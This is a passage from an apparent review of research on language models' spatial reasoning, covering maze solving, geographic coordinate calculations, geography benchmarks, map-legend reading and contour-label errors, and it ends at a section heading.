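Three of the models did far better with the list, although most people would probably find the grid easier. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have no general grasp of space and rely on methods that suit one format. The list gives every possible move directly, so a model can search it without working out which cells are next to each other. An answer counted as correct only if it matched one particular route, even though some mazes had several. This may have lowered the scores, but it applied to both formats and doesn't obviously explain the gap.

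Li and colleagues also asked about distances within a maze and then repeated the first question. Claude sometimes referred back to its earlier analysis, while Gemini and GPT-5 mini generally worked out the answer again from scratch. Li and colleagues count this against Gemini and GPT-5 mini, but it is weak evidence about whether a model has an internal representation of the maze's layout, because a careful person might also check the answer again.

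Newer and larger models do much better on grids. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) asked models to find the shortest path through 110 generated maze images without using tools. On the 100 standard mazes, GPT-5.5 solved 96% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 31% from images but 90% when given the correct grid as text, so most of its errors came from reading the picture. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the previous generation of Claude models, rose from 6% to 80% with the same change. The scoring accepted any of the shortest paths, up to 50 per maze, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues. They still make it unlikely that text grids are a lasting obstacle for language models.

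Rodríguez Salgado doubts that the high scores show spatial understanding. The models typically wrote out the image as a grid and then searched for a path one step at a time. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes instead of 96. It solved four of ten 20-by-20 mazes and ran into its token limit.

A search that works on newly generated mazes is unlike recalling familiar ones, so the result counts against the simplest version of the pattern-matching argument, even though the search is certainly unlike a person glancing at a maze. The result shows that a model can compute over a layout it has been given, but not whether it could form the layout itself from a walk or from scattered descriptions.

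Models seem to do worse at moving through a maze than at planning a path on paper. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) tested models as agents with a limited number of steps. On mazes of 5 by 4 cells or more, the small models, including GPT-5 mini, did no better than an agent that moved at random. In a few runs on one type of maze, with twice the usual step limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. Both did far worse than people, according to the paper.

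### How far small models stand in for large ones

When a small model handles a new journey, researchers can rule out recall because they know what the model was trained on. Vafa and colleagues know every route that TaxiGPT saw, and Xia and colleagues know that no text describes their city. Ruling out recall is nearly impossible with a commercial model and a real city. Also, if even one model, with 500 million parameters, can assemble a city from statements about pairs of places, then learning from text does not in itself prevent a model from forming a layout.

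The failures are less likely to apply to reasoning models. The taxi models had to choose every turn immediately, whereas a reasoning model can write down where it is, list the streets and check the next move. GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes without reasoning and 96 with it. Xia and colleagues' model had also lost its general language abilities during training, so it could not have reasoned about a detour in words.

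The effect of the training routes may be the finding most relevant to large models. Models trained only on efficient routes failed after a few wrong turns, and the one trained on aimless wandering did not. Writing about cities is closer to the efficient routes, since guidebooks and driving directions describe good routes and seldom explain how to recover from a mistake. But large models are also trained on coordinates, addresses and descriptions of the same streets from many points of view, which the taxi models never had.

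Vafa and colleagues also tried their compression test on larger models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted a new clue after one set of statements and rejected the same clue after another set that left the same arrangements possible. Three people can sit in six ways, so a reasoning model of 2026 could list all six and check each one.

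## Whether wrong answers come from missing facts or failed calculation

A question about real places, unlike a maze printed in the prompt, tests memory as well as calculation, and a wrong answer may come from either. Many researchers in geographic information science, the field behind digital maps and location databases, accept that language models have absorbed a great deal of geography but doubt that the models can compute with it reliably. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, therefore recommends that ordinary code calculate every distance, total and ratio beforehand, and that the model only interpret the numbers.

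Missing facts and failed calculation should produce different errors. If a model lacks the facts, it should do well once the prompt contains correct coordinates, and its mistakes should cluster in places that few people write about. If it fails at the calculation, it should still make mistakes when given the coordinates, and about as often for Chicago as for a village in Chad.

A model can also have learned a fact but have trouble retrieving it. Perez summarises a 2023 study called GeoLLM, in which models estimated population density and wealth poorly from latitude and longitude alone. They did much better after fine-tuning on prompts that also gave the address and nearby places. A model that fails to name the town at a coordinate may therefore still have learned a lot about that town.

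### A distance and an area, worked out

Truong and colleagues include a distance question about two points in Brazil, at 2.13° S, 47.56° W and 22.63° S, 47.05° W. The latitudes differ by 20.5° and the longitudes by 0.51°. The haversine formula uses half of each difference:

$$a = \sin^2(10.25^\circ) + \cos(2.13^\circ)\cos(22.63^\circ)\sin^2(0.255^\circ) \approx 0.03166 + 0.00002 = 0.03168$$

$$d = 2 \times 6371 \times \arcsin\sqrt{0.03168} \approx 2{,}280 \text{ km}$$

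The longitudes barely affect the distance because one point is nearly due south of the other. A model could skip the trigonometry, multiply the 20.5-degree difference in latitude by 111.2 km per degree, and get the same answer to the nearest kilometre.

A similar shortcut works for some pairs of places that look much harder. Djenné in Mali and Parbhani in India are 8,610.5 km apart. Multiplying the difference in longitude by the cosine of the average latitude and then applying Pythagoras' theorem gives about 8,687 km, less than 1% too high. So a fairly accurate estimate doesn't prove that a model has done spherical geometry.

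Areas are less forgiving. One of the test's polygons is a thin triangle with corners at El Mansouria and Beni Enzar in Morocco and Menzel Abderhaman in Tunisia. Its area is 30,829 km², but the flat shortcut gives about 54,000 km². The longest side, about 1,600 km, curves northward on the globe and cuts into the triangle. The correct method is L'Huilier's theorem:

$$\tan\frac{E}{4} = \sqrt{\tan\frac{s}{2}\,\tan\frac{s-a}{2}\,\tan\frac{s-b}{2}\,\tan\frac{s-c}{2}}, \qquad \text{area} = R^2 E$$

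Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the sides as angles seen from the centre of the Earth, and $s$ is half their sum. A model has to work out three great-circle distances before it can use the formula. In this triangle the sides are about 0.183, 0.251 and 0.068 radians. With these rounded values, $s$ equals the longest side, which makes one of the factors zero and therefore the area zero. A model can know the right formula and still get a useless answer because it rounded too early.

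### Seventeen tasks on coordinates and places

Truong and colleagues tested 14 models, without tools, on 17 tasks. Nine of the tasks need only the coordinates in the prompt, and the other eight also need knowledge of real places. The models could write out their working, but the researchers turned extended reasoning off or kept it low for nearly all of them. All the models date from January 2026 or earlier.

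| Task | What it mainly needs | Mean of 14 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest box around several points | Calculation | 97.6% | 100% |
| Great-circle distance | Calculation | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Starting compass bearing | Calculation | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| Conversion to another map coordinate system | Calculation | 39.3% | 90.8% |
| Point part of the way along a route | Calculation | 16.1% | 71.4% |
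| Area of a polygon | Calculation | 11.0% | 53.9% |
| Which of four places with the same name is at a coordinate | Facts | 99.5% | 100% |
| Name of the place at a coordinate | Facts | 7.3% | 23.0% |

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, scored 99.9% on both distances and bearings. The paper defines its numerical scores as 100% minus the average percentage error, but its error analysis counts answers as right or wrong within a tolerance. Whichever measure the 99.9% reflects, GPT-5.1 almost never gave a bad distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at naming places but failed on 77% of them.

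These results are evidence against the view that models know the geography but can't do the calculations. The best models did simple calculations far more reliably than they recalled places. The view fits the weaker models better. Twelve of the 14 models scored higher on the tasks that involve real places, and the average gap across all the models was about ten points. But the two groups of tasks are not equally hard. For example, a model needs only rough knowledge to tell four places called Springfield apart when the prompt gives the coordinates of one of them.

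Calculating a polygon's area is the clearest case of failed calculation, because the prompt contains every fact the model needs. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on this task. For a polygon of 371,518 km² in eastern Australia, GPT-4.1 named the right method, skipped most of the arithmetic and answered 2,200,000 km². When converting coordinates to Web Mercator, the system most online maps use, models were usually right about the east–west coordinate, which takes one multiplication. Most of their errors were in the north–south coordinate, which requires a tangent and a logarithm.

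Some of the other low scores reflect strict marking. GPT-4.1 got no credit for a midpoint that was about 8 km off on a route of about 4,200 km from Chicago to Venezuela, because the tolerance was 0.01°, or roughly 1 km. Most of its errors in converting between decimal degrees and degrees, minutes and seconds were differences in the number of decimal places, such as "30" instead of "30.0".

A few scores are so low that they are more likely to come from problems with the format of the answers than from missing facts or bad arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.5% at grouping cities by continent, while Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 96.5%. Mistral Small picked the nearest of four cities 0.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

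At least one answer in the key is also doubtful. A sample question asks for the direction from a point in Kenya or Uganda (0.06° N, 34.29° E) to one in Portugal (40.25° N, 8.39° W), and the key gives west. The shortest route starts at a bearing of about 321°, which is closer to north than to west. West is right only if a degree of longitude counts the same as a degree of latitude. GPT-5.1 calculated bearings almost perfectly but scored 70.7% on this easier-looking task, perhaps partly because of the answer key.

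### How much geography the models remember

When models named the wrong place, they still got the country right about four times in five. Across the 14 models, accuracy was 59–97% for the country, 26–73% for the province or state and 1–23% for the city. Given the coordinates of Villanueva in Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, a larger town in the same region. The models seem to know roughly where places are but lack finer detail.

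Truong and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised pairs of coordinates and names. They shifted the coordinates at random, typically by up to 1 km, and accuracy hardly changed, staying between 79% and 82% for countries and between 6% and 9% for cities. They conclude that the models understand coordinates and do not merely remember strings of digits.

The test rules out a model that needs an exact match, but not one that stores a list of coordinates and picks the nearest entry. A shift of 1 km changes a latitude by about 0.009°, which changes the leading digits little or not at all and rarely moves a point into a different city, let alone another country. Shifts of 20 or 50 km would have been more informative.

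Another of their tests gives better evidence that the models had not memorised a database. The prompt gave the name of a city and its latitude, and the model had to supply the longitude to within 0.1°. The average score was 8.3% and the best was 12.4%, far below what a model that had memorised the database would have scored.

Facts are even scarcer at street level. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes 82 questions about West Lafayette, a university town in Indiana. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, answered 3.1% correctly from memory and 99.3% with tools that looked up places and did the calculations. This improvement doesn't separate the two explanations, because the tools supplied both the facts and the arithmetic. A preliminary test separates them better because it required no calculation. Asked only for the coordinates of a place, or the place at given coordinates,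 GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash were off by hundreds of metres to several kilometres on average, so the facts must have been missing or out of reach. More reasoning effort also did not materially help GPT-6 Luna on the main questions.

### Adding coordinates and training on calculations

Truong and colleagues tested whether coordinates would correct wrong answers by adding them to 22 direction questions designed to expose human-like distortions. GPT-4.1's score rose from 41% to 64%. On the ten questions about misleading countries and states, its correct answers rose from seven to ten. Like GPT-4 in the study by Fulman and colleagues, it had probably already learned the coordinates but hadn't used them.

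On eight of the other questions it scored zero both times. Truong and colleagues suspect deeper limits in spatial reasoning. But GPT-4.1 got more than 97% on bearings between pairs of coordinates, so a score of zero on directions with the coordinates in the prompt may have more to do with how those eight questions were worded or marked.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on about 35,000 of their own examples. If calculation is a skill and geography is a set of facts, training on calculations should improve the model's calculation but do little for its knowledge of geography.

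| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a polygon | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| Point part of the way along a route | 6.4% | 25.3% |
| Starting compass bearing | 90.5% | 78.2% |
| City that lies far from the other four | 8.1% | 64.6% |
| Grouping cities by country or continent | 99.7% | 74.5% |
| Which of four places with the same name | 99.7% | 82.6% |
| Name of the place at a coordinate | 0.8% | 1.7% |

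After training, the overall score rose by 4.3 points on the calculation tasks and fell by 1.6 on the others. Scores for areas and place names changed as expected, but scores for bearings fell. The largest gain was in picking the odd city out, which requires knowing where the cities are. Before training, the model scored 8% on that task, below the 20% it would get by guessing, so the training may mostly have taught it what kind of answer to give.

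### MultiGlobeQA and the claim that calculation is the bottleneck

*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, gives more direct evidence of failed calculation. The researchers generated 46,060 questions about places in 201 countries and territories and translated them into 16 languages. The questions cover distance, direction, containment, borders, shapes and other relations, and a program computed each answer from a geographic database. The researchers tested eight open models and Gemini 3 Flash, mainly on 4,979 of the English questions.

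The baseline each model is compared with always gives the most common answer for that type of question, such as "false" when most answers are false. It scores 28.8%.

| What the model had | Lowest score | Highest score | Models above 28.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 12.4% | 22.7% | 0 of 9 |
| The question, with explicit reasoning | 4.5% | 24.6% | 0 of 9 |
| Web search and code | 14.2% | 31.8% | 1 of 9 |
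| A geographic database and code | 29.5% | 49.0% | 9 of 9 |
| Supplied facts | 29.6% | 57.0% | 9 of 9 |
| Supplied facts and code | 13.5% | 65.3% | 8 of 9 |

The scores from memory are low partly because a model gets no credit for declining to answer, while the baseline answers every question. The lowest-scoring model, gpt-oss-120B, declined to answer 76% of the questions and was right on about half of the rest. But Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 answered more than 90% and still scored below the baseline. Most of the correct answers were to true-or-false questions. On the other questions, no open model got more than 5.9% right, and Gemini got 11.6%.

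Explicit reasoning lowered the scores of seven of the nine models. In the worst case, gpt-oss-20B fell from 16.5% to 4.5%, but 87% of its answers hit the output limit before they were complete. Several other models also hit the limit. Qwen3.5-35B declined to answer more often, which is reasonable when a model lacks a town's location. Longer reasoning can't produce the distance between Mbélé and Bilsem, two places in one of the questions, if the model has no information about where they are.

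Böckling and colleagues conclude that calculation is the bottleneck, because even with all the facts and a code interpreter, the best of the nine models, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 65.3%. Extended thinking and more room to write raised this to about 68%. However, supplying facts improved scores more than adding code did. The average score across the nine models rose from about 17% from memory to 45% with supplied facts, and to 54% with both facts and code.

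That leaves 46% of the questions without a correct answer, and calculation may still explain those. The researchers recorded how each attempt ended:

| Outcome with supplied facts and code | Average of nine models | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 53.7% | 65.3% |
| Wrong answer | 16.2% | 19.5% |
| Declined to answer | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| Ran out of steps or finished without a valid answer | 15.4% | 6.2% |
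| Technical error, mostly a prompt that had grown too long | 6.8% | 2.4% |

On average, only about a third of the failures were wrong answers. Each model had ten steps and a limited amount of text per step. GLM-4.7-Flash reached a limit on 68% of the questions and scored 13.5%. With extended thinking and more room, it scored 53.1%. On the 3,619 questions where no model had a technical error, the best score was 75.2%. The test conditions therefore explain some, but not all, of the shortfall.

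The marking is strict for some questions. A distance can be off by 5% or a few kilometres, whichever is larger, but a list of pharmacies has to match the key exactly. Böckling and colleagues argue that models are usually wrong by a wide margin, because only 9% of answers earned partial credit on their second, graded measure. But for distances and areas, that measure assigns the maximum error to any answer outside the tolerance, so an error of 6% counts the same as one of 600%. They also report that many of the wrong lists were near misses.

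### Grid codes and outdated software

With supplied facts and code, the models averaged 86% on questions about coordinates and 85% on direction, but 26% on shapes, 24% on what lies within a given distance of a place, and 11% on grid codes. More than half of the within-distance questions ask how many people live in the area, and the models almost never got those right.

Systems such as H3 and S2 divide the Earth's surface into cells of many sizes and label each with a long grid code, so that programs can find nearby points quickly. People don't memorize these codes and would use software to find one. The models tried to do the same, but on 61% of these questions the programs they wrote called a function that does not exist in the H3 library, usually by a name from an earlier version. Qwen3.8-27B made this mistake on 5% of the questions and gpt-oss-120B on 96%. These errors came from outdated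 knowledge of the software and had little to do with the models' grasp of space.

However, only 346 of the 4,979 questions belong to the grid category. Without them, the average score with supplied facts and code would rise from 54% to about 57%. Even if Qwen3.8-27B got every grid question wrong, removing them would raise its score to at most 70%. A separate group of questions about converting locations also asks for grid codes, so the full effect of grid codes is somewhat larger, but they can't explain most of the failures.

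Other questions are odd in a different way, because a program built them by filling templates with names from the database. One is "Does Gooddays lie upstream or downstream of 7-Eleven?" Declining to answer this is not evidence that a model is weak in geography.

Böckling and colleagues also tested a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 109 questions with supplied facts. It scored 73.4%, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 52.9% on the same questions, or 64.2% with extended thinking. These questions are harder than the full set, on which Qwen scored 65.3%. Fable also worked in its own software, with no limit on steps and access to any code library, so the two tests differed in more than the model.

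Fable correctly answered all 53 questions that at least four of the nine models had solved. It also solved seven of the 28 that none of the nine had solved, so at least those seven could be answered from the supplied facts. The other 21 may be too hard for current models, or may have wrong answers in the key, since the database has gaps and errors.

So calculation is one of several bottlenecks for the open models. For the strongest models, the only evidence that it is a bottleneck is 29 failures on deliberately difficult questions, and the researchers do not say how many of those involved a mistaken calculation.

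### Regional gaps in the answers

Comparing regions offers another way to separate the explanations. Geometry is the same everywhere, whereas the amount of text about a place varies greatly. Truong and colleagues found large regional differences in naming places and much smaller ones in calculating distances:

| Region | Name of the place at a coordinate | Distance | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 14.7% | 78.9% | 68.6% |
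| Western Europe | 11.0% | 80.6% | 69.2% |
| Africa | 4.5% | 78.1% | 79.4% |
| East Asia | 3.8% | 78.2% | 62.3% |
| South Asia | 2.6% | 77.4% | 72.7% |

The regional scores for distance do not average to the 90.6% reported overall, so they are useful only for comparing regions. Africa had the best score of any region on bearings but one of the worst on names, which suggests that the gap in naming places comes from missing facts.

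Besides uneven knowledge, the spacing of towns may affect scores. Any answer other than the listed city is marked wrong, even a neighboring town. Where towns are close together, as in much of India and eastern China, a model will pick the wrong one more often, even if it knows the area as well as it knows others.

Other tests show similar gaps. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists from Wikipedia, found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) asked models to reconstruct recorded journeys and found differences of up to 50% between Africa and North America. GPT-4.1 was an exception in South Asia, where most of the journeys were hiking trails in Bhutan. Gaps also appear within the United States. Choudhary and colleagues found generally larger errors for West Lafayette and Indianapolis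 than for Chicago and New York, though they asked only ten questions of each kind per city.

Models also rate places differently by region. Perez cites a 2024 study in which models rated people and places in Africa and other poorer regions lower on qualities such as attractiveness, morality and intelligence. Correct coordinates would not remove these prejudices.

When answering from memory in MultiGlobeQA, eight of the nine models scored up to 5.8 points higher on high-income countries than on low-income ones. If missing facts were the whole cause, supplying them should have closed the gap. But when the prompt included the facts, all nine models scored higher on high-income countries, by 2.3 to 9.0 points. One possible reason is that the supplied facts were uneven. The typical prompt for a high-income country was 1.4 times as long as for a low-income one, because the databases record more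 about high-income countries. A familiar name may also help a model make sense of the facts it receives, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### When the model and the tester mean different things

Some answers are marked wrong because the model and the researchers define a word differently, rather than because of a missing fact or a failed calculation. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked eight open models of up to 8 billion parameters whether pairs of British electoral wards were close. The researchers counted anything up to 47.76 km as close but did not tell the models. Their answers suggest that four of the models used a cutoff between 17 and 21 km, which many people in Britain would probably find more sensible. When the researchers marked each model by its own cutoff, the accuracy of one Mistral model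 rose from 51% to 65%.

Radouane and colleagues then added measurements such as the distance to the prompt, along with the threshold, but the answers did not improve. If a prompt says that two wards are 16 km apart and that "close" means within 47.76 km, the model only has to compare the two numbers. These small models evidently had trouble using facts in the prompt. Larger models can have the same trouble when a user contradicts the facts. Perez gave 16 configurations of open models a correct summary of a neighbourhood and a false claim about it, and found that resistance to the claim depended more on the model's family and generation than on its size.

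The terms for containment can also be confusing. In *Evaluating Intrinsic Geospatial Topological Reasoning in LLMs*, Xie, Hsu and colleagues (2025) asked models how US states and time zones relate to each other, with eight technical terms as the possible answers. A state inside a time zone is "within" it if it doesn't touch the zone's edge, and "covered by" it if it does. Everyday English doesn't make this distinction. The researchers asked 160 questions, first without explaining the terms, then with definitions, and then with definitions and instructions to work step by step.

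| Model | Question alone | With definitions | With definitions and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 66.9% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| o3-mini | 66.3% | 75.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 39.4% | 35.0% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 27.5% | 21.9% | 25.6% |

Definitions alone raised the scores of the three strongest models by 9 to 13 points, so part of their problem was understanding the terms. The other two models did no better with definitions. Some models wrote that a state touched the edge of a time zone but still answered "within".

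Xie and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to weak reasoning rather than missing data, and their best evidence is the two DeepSeek models. According to the paper, reasoning models are trained on the same original text as their ordinary counterparts and then receive extra training in reasoning. Both DeepSeek models should therefore have learned from the same information about states and time zones, yet when given the same definitions and steps, DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 88% and DeepSeek-Chat scored 26%. The comparison is imperfect because a model that writes out its reasoning also has more chances to recall a fact. DeepSeek-Reasoner may have recalled borders that DeepSeek-Chat had also learned but did not retrieve.

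## Whether models can read labels, legends and scales on a map image

When the facts are on a map instead of in the prompt's text, a model has to extract them before it can reason about them. To find how far a village is from the nearest hospital, for example, a map reader has to look up the hospital symbol in the legend, find it on the map, match the village's name to its dot, measure the distance between them and convert it with the scale bar. A question about direction also requires the north arrow, which does not always point up the page. If the hospitals are on one sheet and the villages on another, the reader has to find the same location on both. A mistake at any step can make the answer wrong, and the answer alone rarely shows which step failed.

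### Tests from 2025

MapEval (Dihan and colleagues, 2025) has 700 multiple-choice questions like those a traveller might ask when planning a trip, such as where to find the nearest place of a certain kind. *CartoMapQA* (Ung, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on MapEval when they were given Google Maps images than when they were given selected text or could query a map service. But MapEval's questions combine many steps, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step the model got wrong.

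Ung and colleagues therefore tested the steps separately, using 2,251 questions, most about OpenStreetMap maps of San Jose, Manchester and Melbourne. In the simplest task, a model saw one map symbol by itself and chose its meaning from five options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, identified 82% of the point symbols but only 41% of the line styles and 39% of the area fills. This task partly tests memory of OpenStreetMap's conventions, and many people would probably also need the legend to answer.

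On whole maps, Gemini was good at listing the names of all the places of one type, such as restaurants. It averaged 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong names. Its errors usually came from misreading the lettering or confusing related types, such as restaurants and fast-food shops. It rarely invented a place. It had more trouble naming the two roads that cross at a coloured marker. It named both correctly 60% of the time, while the next best model, OpenAI's o1, did so 42% of the time.

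The researchers also checked 50 of o1's answers to questions about distance. The model read the scale bar's number and unit correctly in 84% of them. In 8%, it tried to interpret the unit as inches or centimetres, which makes no sense for a street map.

The hardest of these tests, *FRIEDA* (Pyo, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), uses maps from real reports on geology, town planning, flood protection and similar subjects. It has 500 questions without answer options, and about 60% of them require two or more maps. Each column for a map element covers the questions that require that element. Many questions require several elements, so they count in more than one column.

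| | All questions | Legend | North arrow | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.9% | 83.6% | 75.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.2% | 37.4% | 56.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5 | 37.2% | 34.1% | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.6% | 31.4% | 51.8% | 30.4% |

The gap between people and models is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Pyo and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of its three annotators agreed with the answer key, so the human score could hardly have fallen below two-thirds. The models' direction scores are also inflated, because an answer counted as correct if it was within one step of the right one on an eight-point compass. Random guessing would succeed 37.5% of the time. The scale scores are based on only 46 questions. None of this comes close to explaining the overall gap of more than 45 points.

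When the researchers mixed in other maps from the same report, Gemini's score fell by less than two points and GPT-5's hardly changed, so choosing the right map was not the main difficulty.

### A rezoning map, step by step

One of the questions in FRIEDA is about a draft rezoning plan for the area around 23rd Avenue and East Union Street in Seattle. It asks which rezone area shares the westernmost boundary of Rezone Area 4. A reader could answer it like this:

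1. Look up Rezone Area 4 in the legend, which shows it as blue diagonal lines.
2. Find the area with blue diagonal lines on the map.
3. Follow it to its western edge and see what is on the other side, which is a pink area.
4. Look up pink in the legend. It stands for Rezone Area 6.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning correctly identifies the blue area, finds its western border and describes the neighbour as pink, but then wrongly matches pink to Rezone Area 5. GPT-5 also answered 5, while Claude Sonnet 4 matched the colour correctly and answered 6. If Gemini's reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, the model got the spatial part of the question right and failed at looking up the colour.

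Among questions on which all three annotators agreed, Pyo and colleagues attributed 26% of Gemini's errors to the legend, more than to any other cause. Another 24% came from lining up information from different maps, and 16% from confusing spatial relations, such as treating an area that only touches another as lying within it. Mistakes with the scale made up 10%, and mistakes with orientation 3%. When an answer contained several mistakes, the researchers counted only the earliest, so these figures may understate later mistakes, such as faulty reasoning about relations.

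### Scores for the models of 2026

No scores for 2026 models on FRIEDA appear to have been published, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains, though other map tests give some indication. *PlanBench-V* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two generations of models on 223 planning maps and reports that Qwen3.6-Plus, the best of the 2026 models, beat GPT-4o, the best of the earlier group, by 27%. Part of this lead may come from the answer key, which an older Qwen model drafted and professional planners then corrected. Every model still had trouble evaluating plans, though only 29 of the 1,629 questions asked for this.

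On the real-world maps of *MapVerse* (2026), models answered 65–80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 16–36% of questions whose answer was a single name or other item. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the scores on the single-answer questions are more informative.

### Matching a number to its contour line

These tests mark only the final answer, and a model can get that right with a crude rule such as "use the nearest label", because on most maps the nearest label is often the right one. To find out whether models use such a rule, Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu drew maps on which it fails (*TerraArt*, 2026).

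Contour lines join points of equal height. Suppose point A is inside a closed line at 900 m, which is itself inside a line at 890 m. The ground rises towards A, so A is higher than most of its surroundings. If the two values were swapped, A would be in a hollow. The lines look the same in both cases, so the reader has to match each number to its line.

A number can sit anywhere along its line. Both lines pass fairly close to A in one place and much farther away in another, so either number can be the one nearer to A. Both numbers stay on their own lines throughout, and only their places along the lines change:

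| Version | Number near A | Number far from A | Correct answer | Answer from the nearest-label rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 900, on the inner line | 890, on the outer line | A is higher | A is higher |
| Conflict | 890, on the outer line | 900, on the inner line | A is higher | A is lower |

Kawakatsu and colleagues made 70 pairs of plots of this kind, showing an abstract quantity instead of height. The two plots in each pair had identical lines, but A was at a peak in one and in a hollow in the other. This gave 140 questions for each version, and guessing would get half of them right.

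| Model | Control | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 73% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |

A model that could not read the plot at all would get about half the questions right by guessing. GPT-6 Luna got only 21% right, so it must be using information from the plot in the wrong way. Following the nearest-label rule would produce a score below chance. Nine of the 12 open and GPT models scored below chance on the conflict version. Sol and Fable scored above chance, so they can't have been following the rule every time.

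Two of the authors answered 108 questions without seeing the answer key and got 107 right, including all 54 conflict questions. Their one mistake was on a question about a trail that barely touches a contour line. This shows that the plots are readable, but not how well ordinary map readers would do, since the two authors knew what the test was about.

### Other explanations for the error

A model might simply misread the digits. When Kawakatsu and colleagues asked the open models to copy out the two numbers, the models read the nearer one no better than the other. Even on plots where a model had copied both numbers correctly, the conflict version significantly lowered accuracy in seven of the eight models with enough usable answers.

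A model might also take the question to be about the number printed nearest to A, as if that number were a spot height. So the researchers told the models to find the innermost closed line around A and the next line outwards. Seven of the eight models that had shown a significant drop in this run still did worse on the conflict version.

A model might also try to follow the right line but slip onto the one next to it. To test this, the researchers placed the misleading number at different distances from A, on the next line in some plots and on the line after that in others. Accuracy rose gradually as the number moved away, from 20% to 62% for Qwen3.8 27B, and the rate was similar for both lines. A model that slipped onto the next line should have been affected mainly by numbers on that line, so the number's distance from A seems to matter more than which line it is on.

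The error also occurs on other kinds of figure. On weather charts, scatter plots and contour maps of real terrain in Japan, misplaced labels lowered the accuracy of most of the open models the researchers could test.

### Magnifying the map

To see whether low resolution caused the error, the researchers magnified the area around A in one version of the plots and enlarged the whole plot two or three times in others. These are the scores on the conflict questions:

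| Model | Original | Magnified area around A | Whole plot, twice the size | Whole plot, three times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 75% | 93% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 99% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 81% | 63% | 67% |

The error disappeared entirely only for GPT-6.1 Sol, and only in the magnified area. Kawakatsu and colleagues note that enlarging the whole plot by the same factor did not eliminate it, so resolution alone can't be the cause. The magnified version also cuts out distant lines, which may have helped.

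They report that both Claude models still had a significant drop in the magnified area, but it shrank from about 24 points to 7 for Fable and from 49 to 19 for Opus. A closer view therefore removes most of the problem for the strongest models.

By contrast, magnifying the area around A widened the gap between the two versions in all seven open models that the researchers tested this way. It helped these models with the control questions but did little for the other questions.

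### Eleven attempted remedies

Enlarging the plot and magnifying part of it were two of eleven remedies that the researchers tried on the open models. Five others changed the prompt:

- adding a sentence to explain that a number gives the value of the line it sits on
- asking the model to list each label, and the line it belongs to, before answering
- giving three worked examples
- prescribing the steps for reading the plot
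- asking the model to check the order of the two values

The other four were tools that let the model zoom in, get a list of the printed numbers with their positions, run code, or use a program to find the value of the innermost labelled line around any point.

None of the eleven removed the error in any open model. Worked examples raised Gemma 4 31B from 73% to 90% on the control questions, but its score on the conflict questions fell from 29% to 25%. The examples seem to have made the model better at the task without changing how it matched numbers to lines.

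The program that returned the line's value almost supplied the answer. If A's line is at 900 and the other number on the plot is 890, A must be on a peak. But Gemma's first query was close to A on only 41 of 280 questions. Even when the program returned the correct value, Gemma answered 71% of the control questions and 48% of the conflict questions correctly.

Kawakatsu and colleagues did not test the prompts and tools on the commercial models, so a one-sentence instruction might still be enough for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

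They also fine-tuned two small open models on 20,000 contour plots. One version of the training data gave only the answers, and the other also explained which number belonged to which line. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model scored on conflict questions than on control questions, so 0 means the error is gone.

| Model and training | Contour plots | Weather charts | Scatter plots | Real terrain |
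|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, untrained | 36 | 8 | 40 | 19 |
| Answers only | 0 | −1 | 38 | 30 |
| With explanations | 5 | 1 | 42 | 30 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, untrained | 23 | 10 | 34 | 20 |
| Answers only | −4 | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| With explanations | −1 | 7 | 38 | 13 |

Training nearly eliminated the error on contour plots. On the other figures, the only significant improvement was for GLM on scatter plots, after training on answers alone. The error on terrain maps remained significant after every kind of training, even though these maps also consist of contour lines. The models apparently learned something about one style of picture rather than how to match labels in general. Both models are small, and the researchers used a light form of training with a single set of plots, so larger or more varied training might work better.

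### How often ordinary maps cause the error

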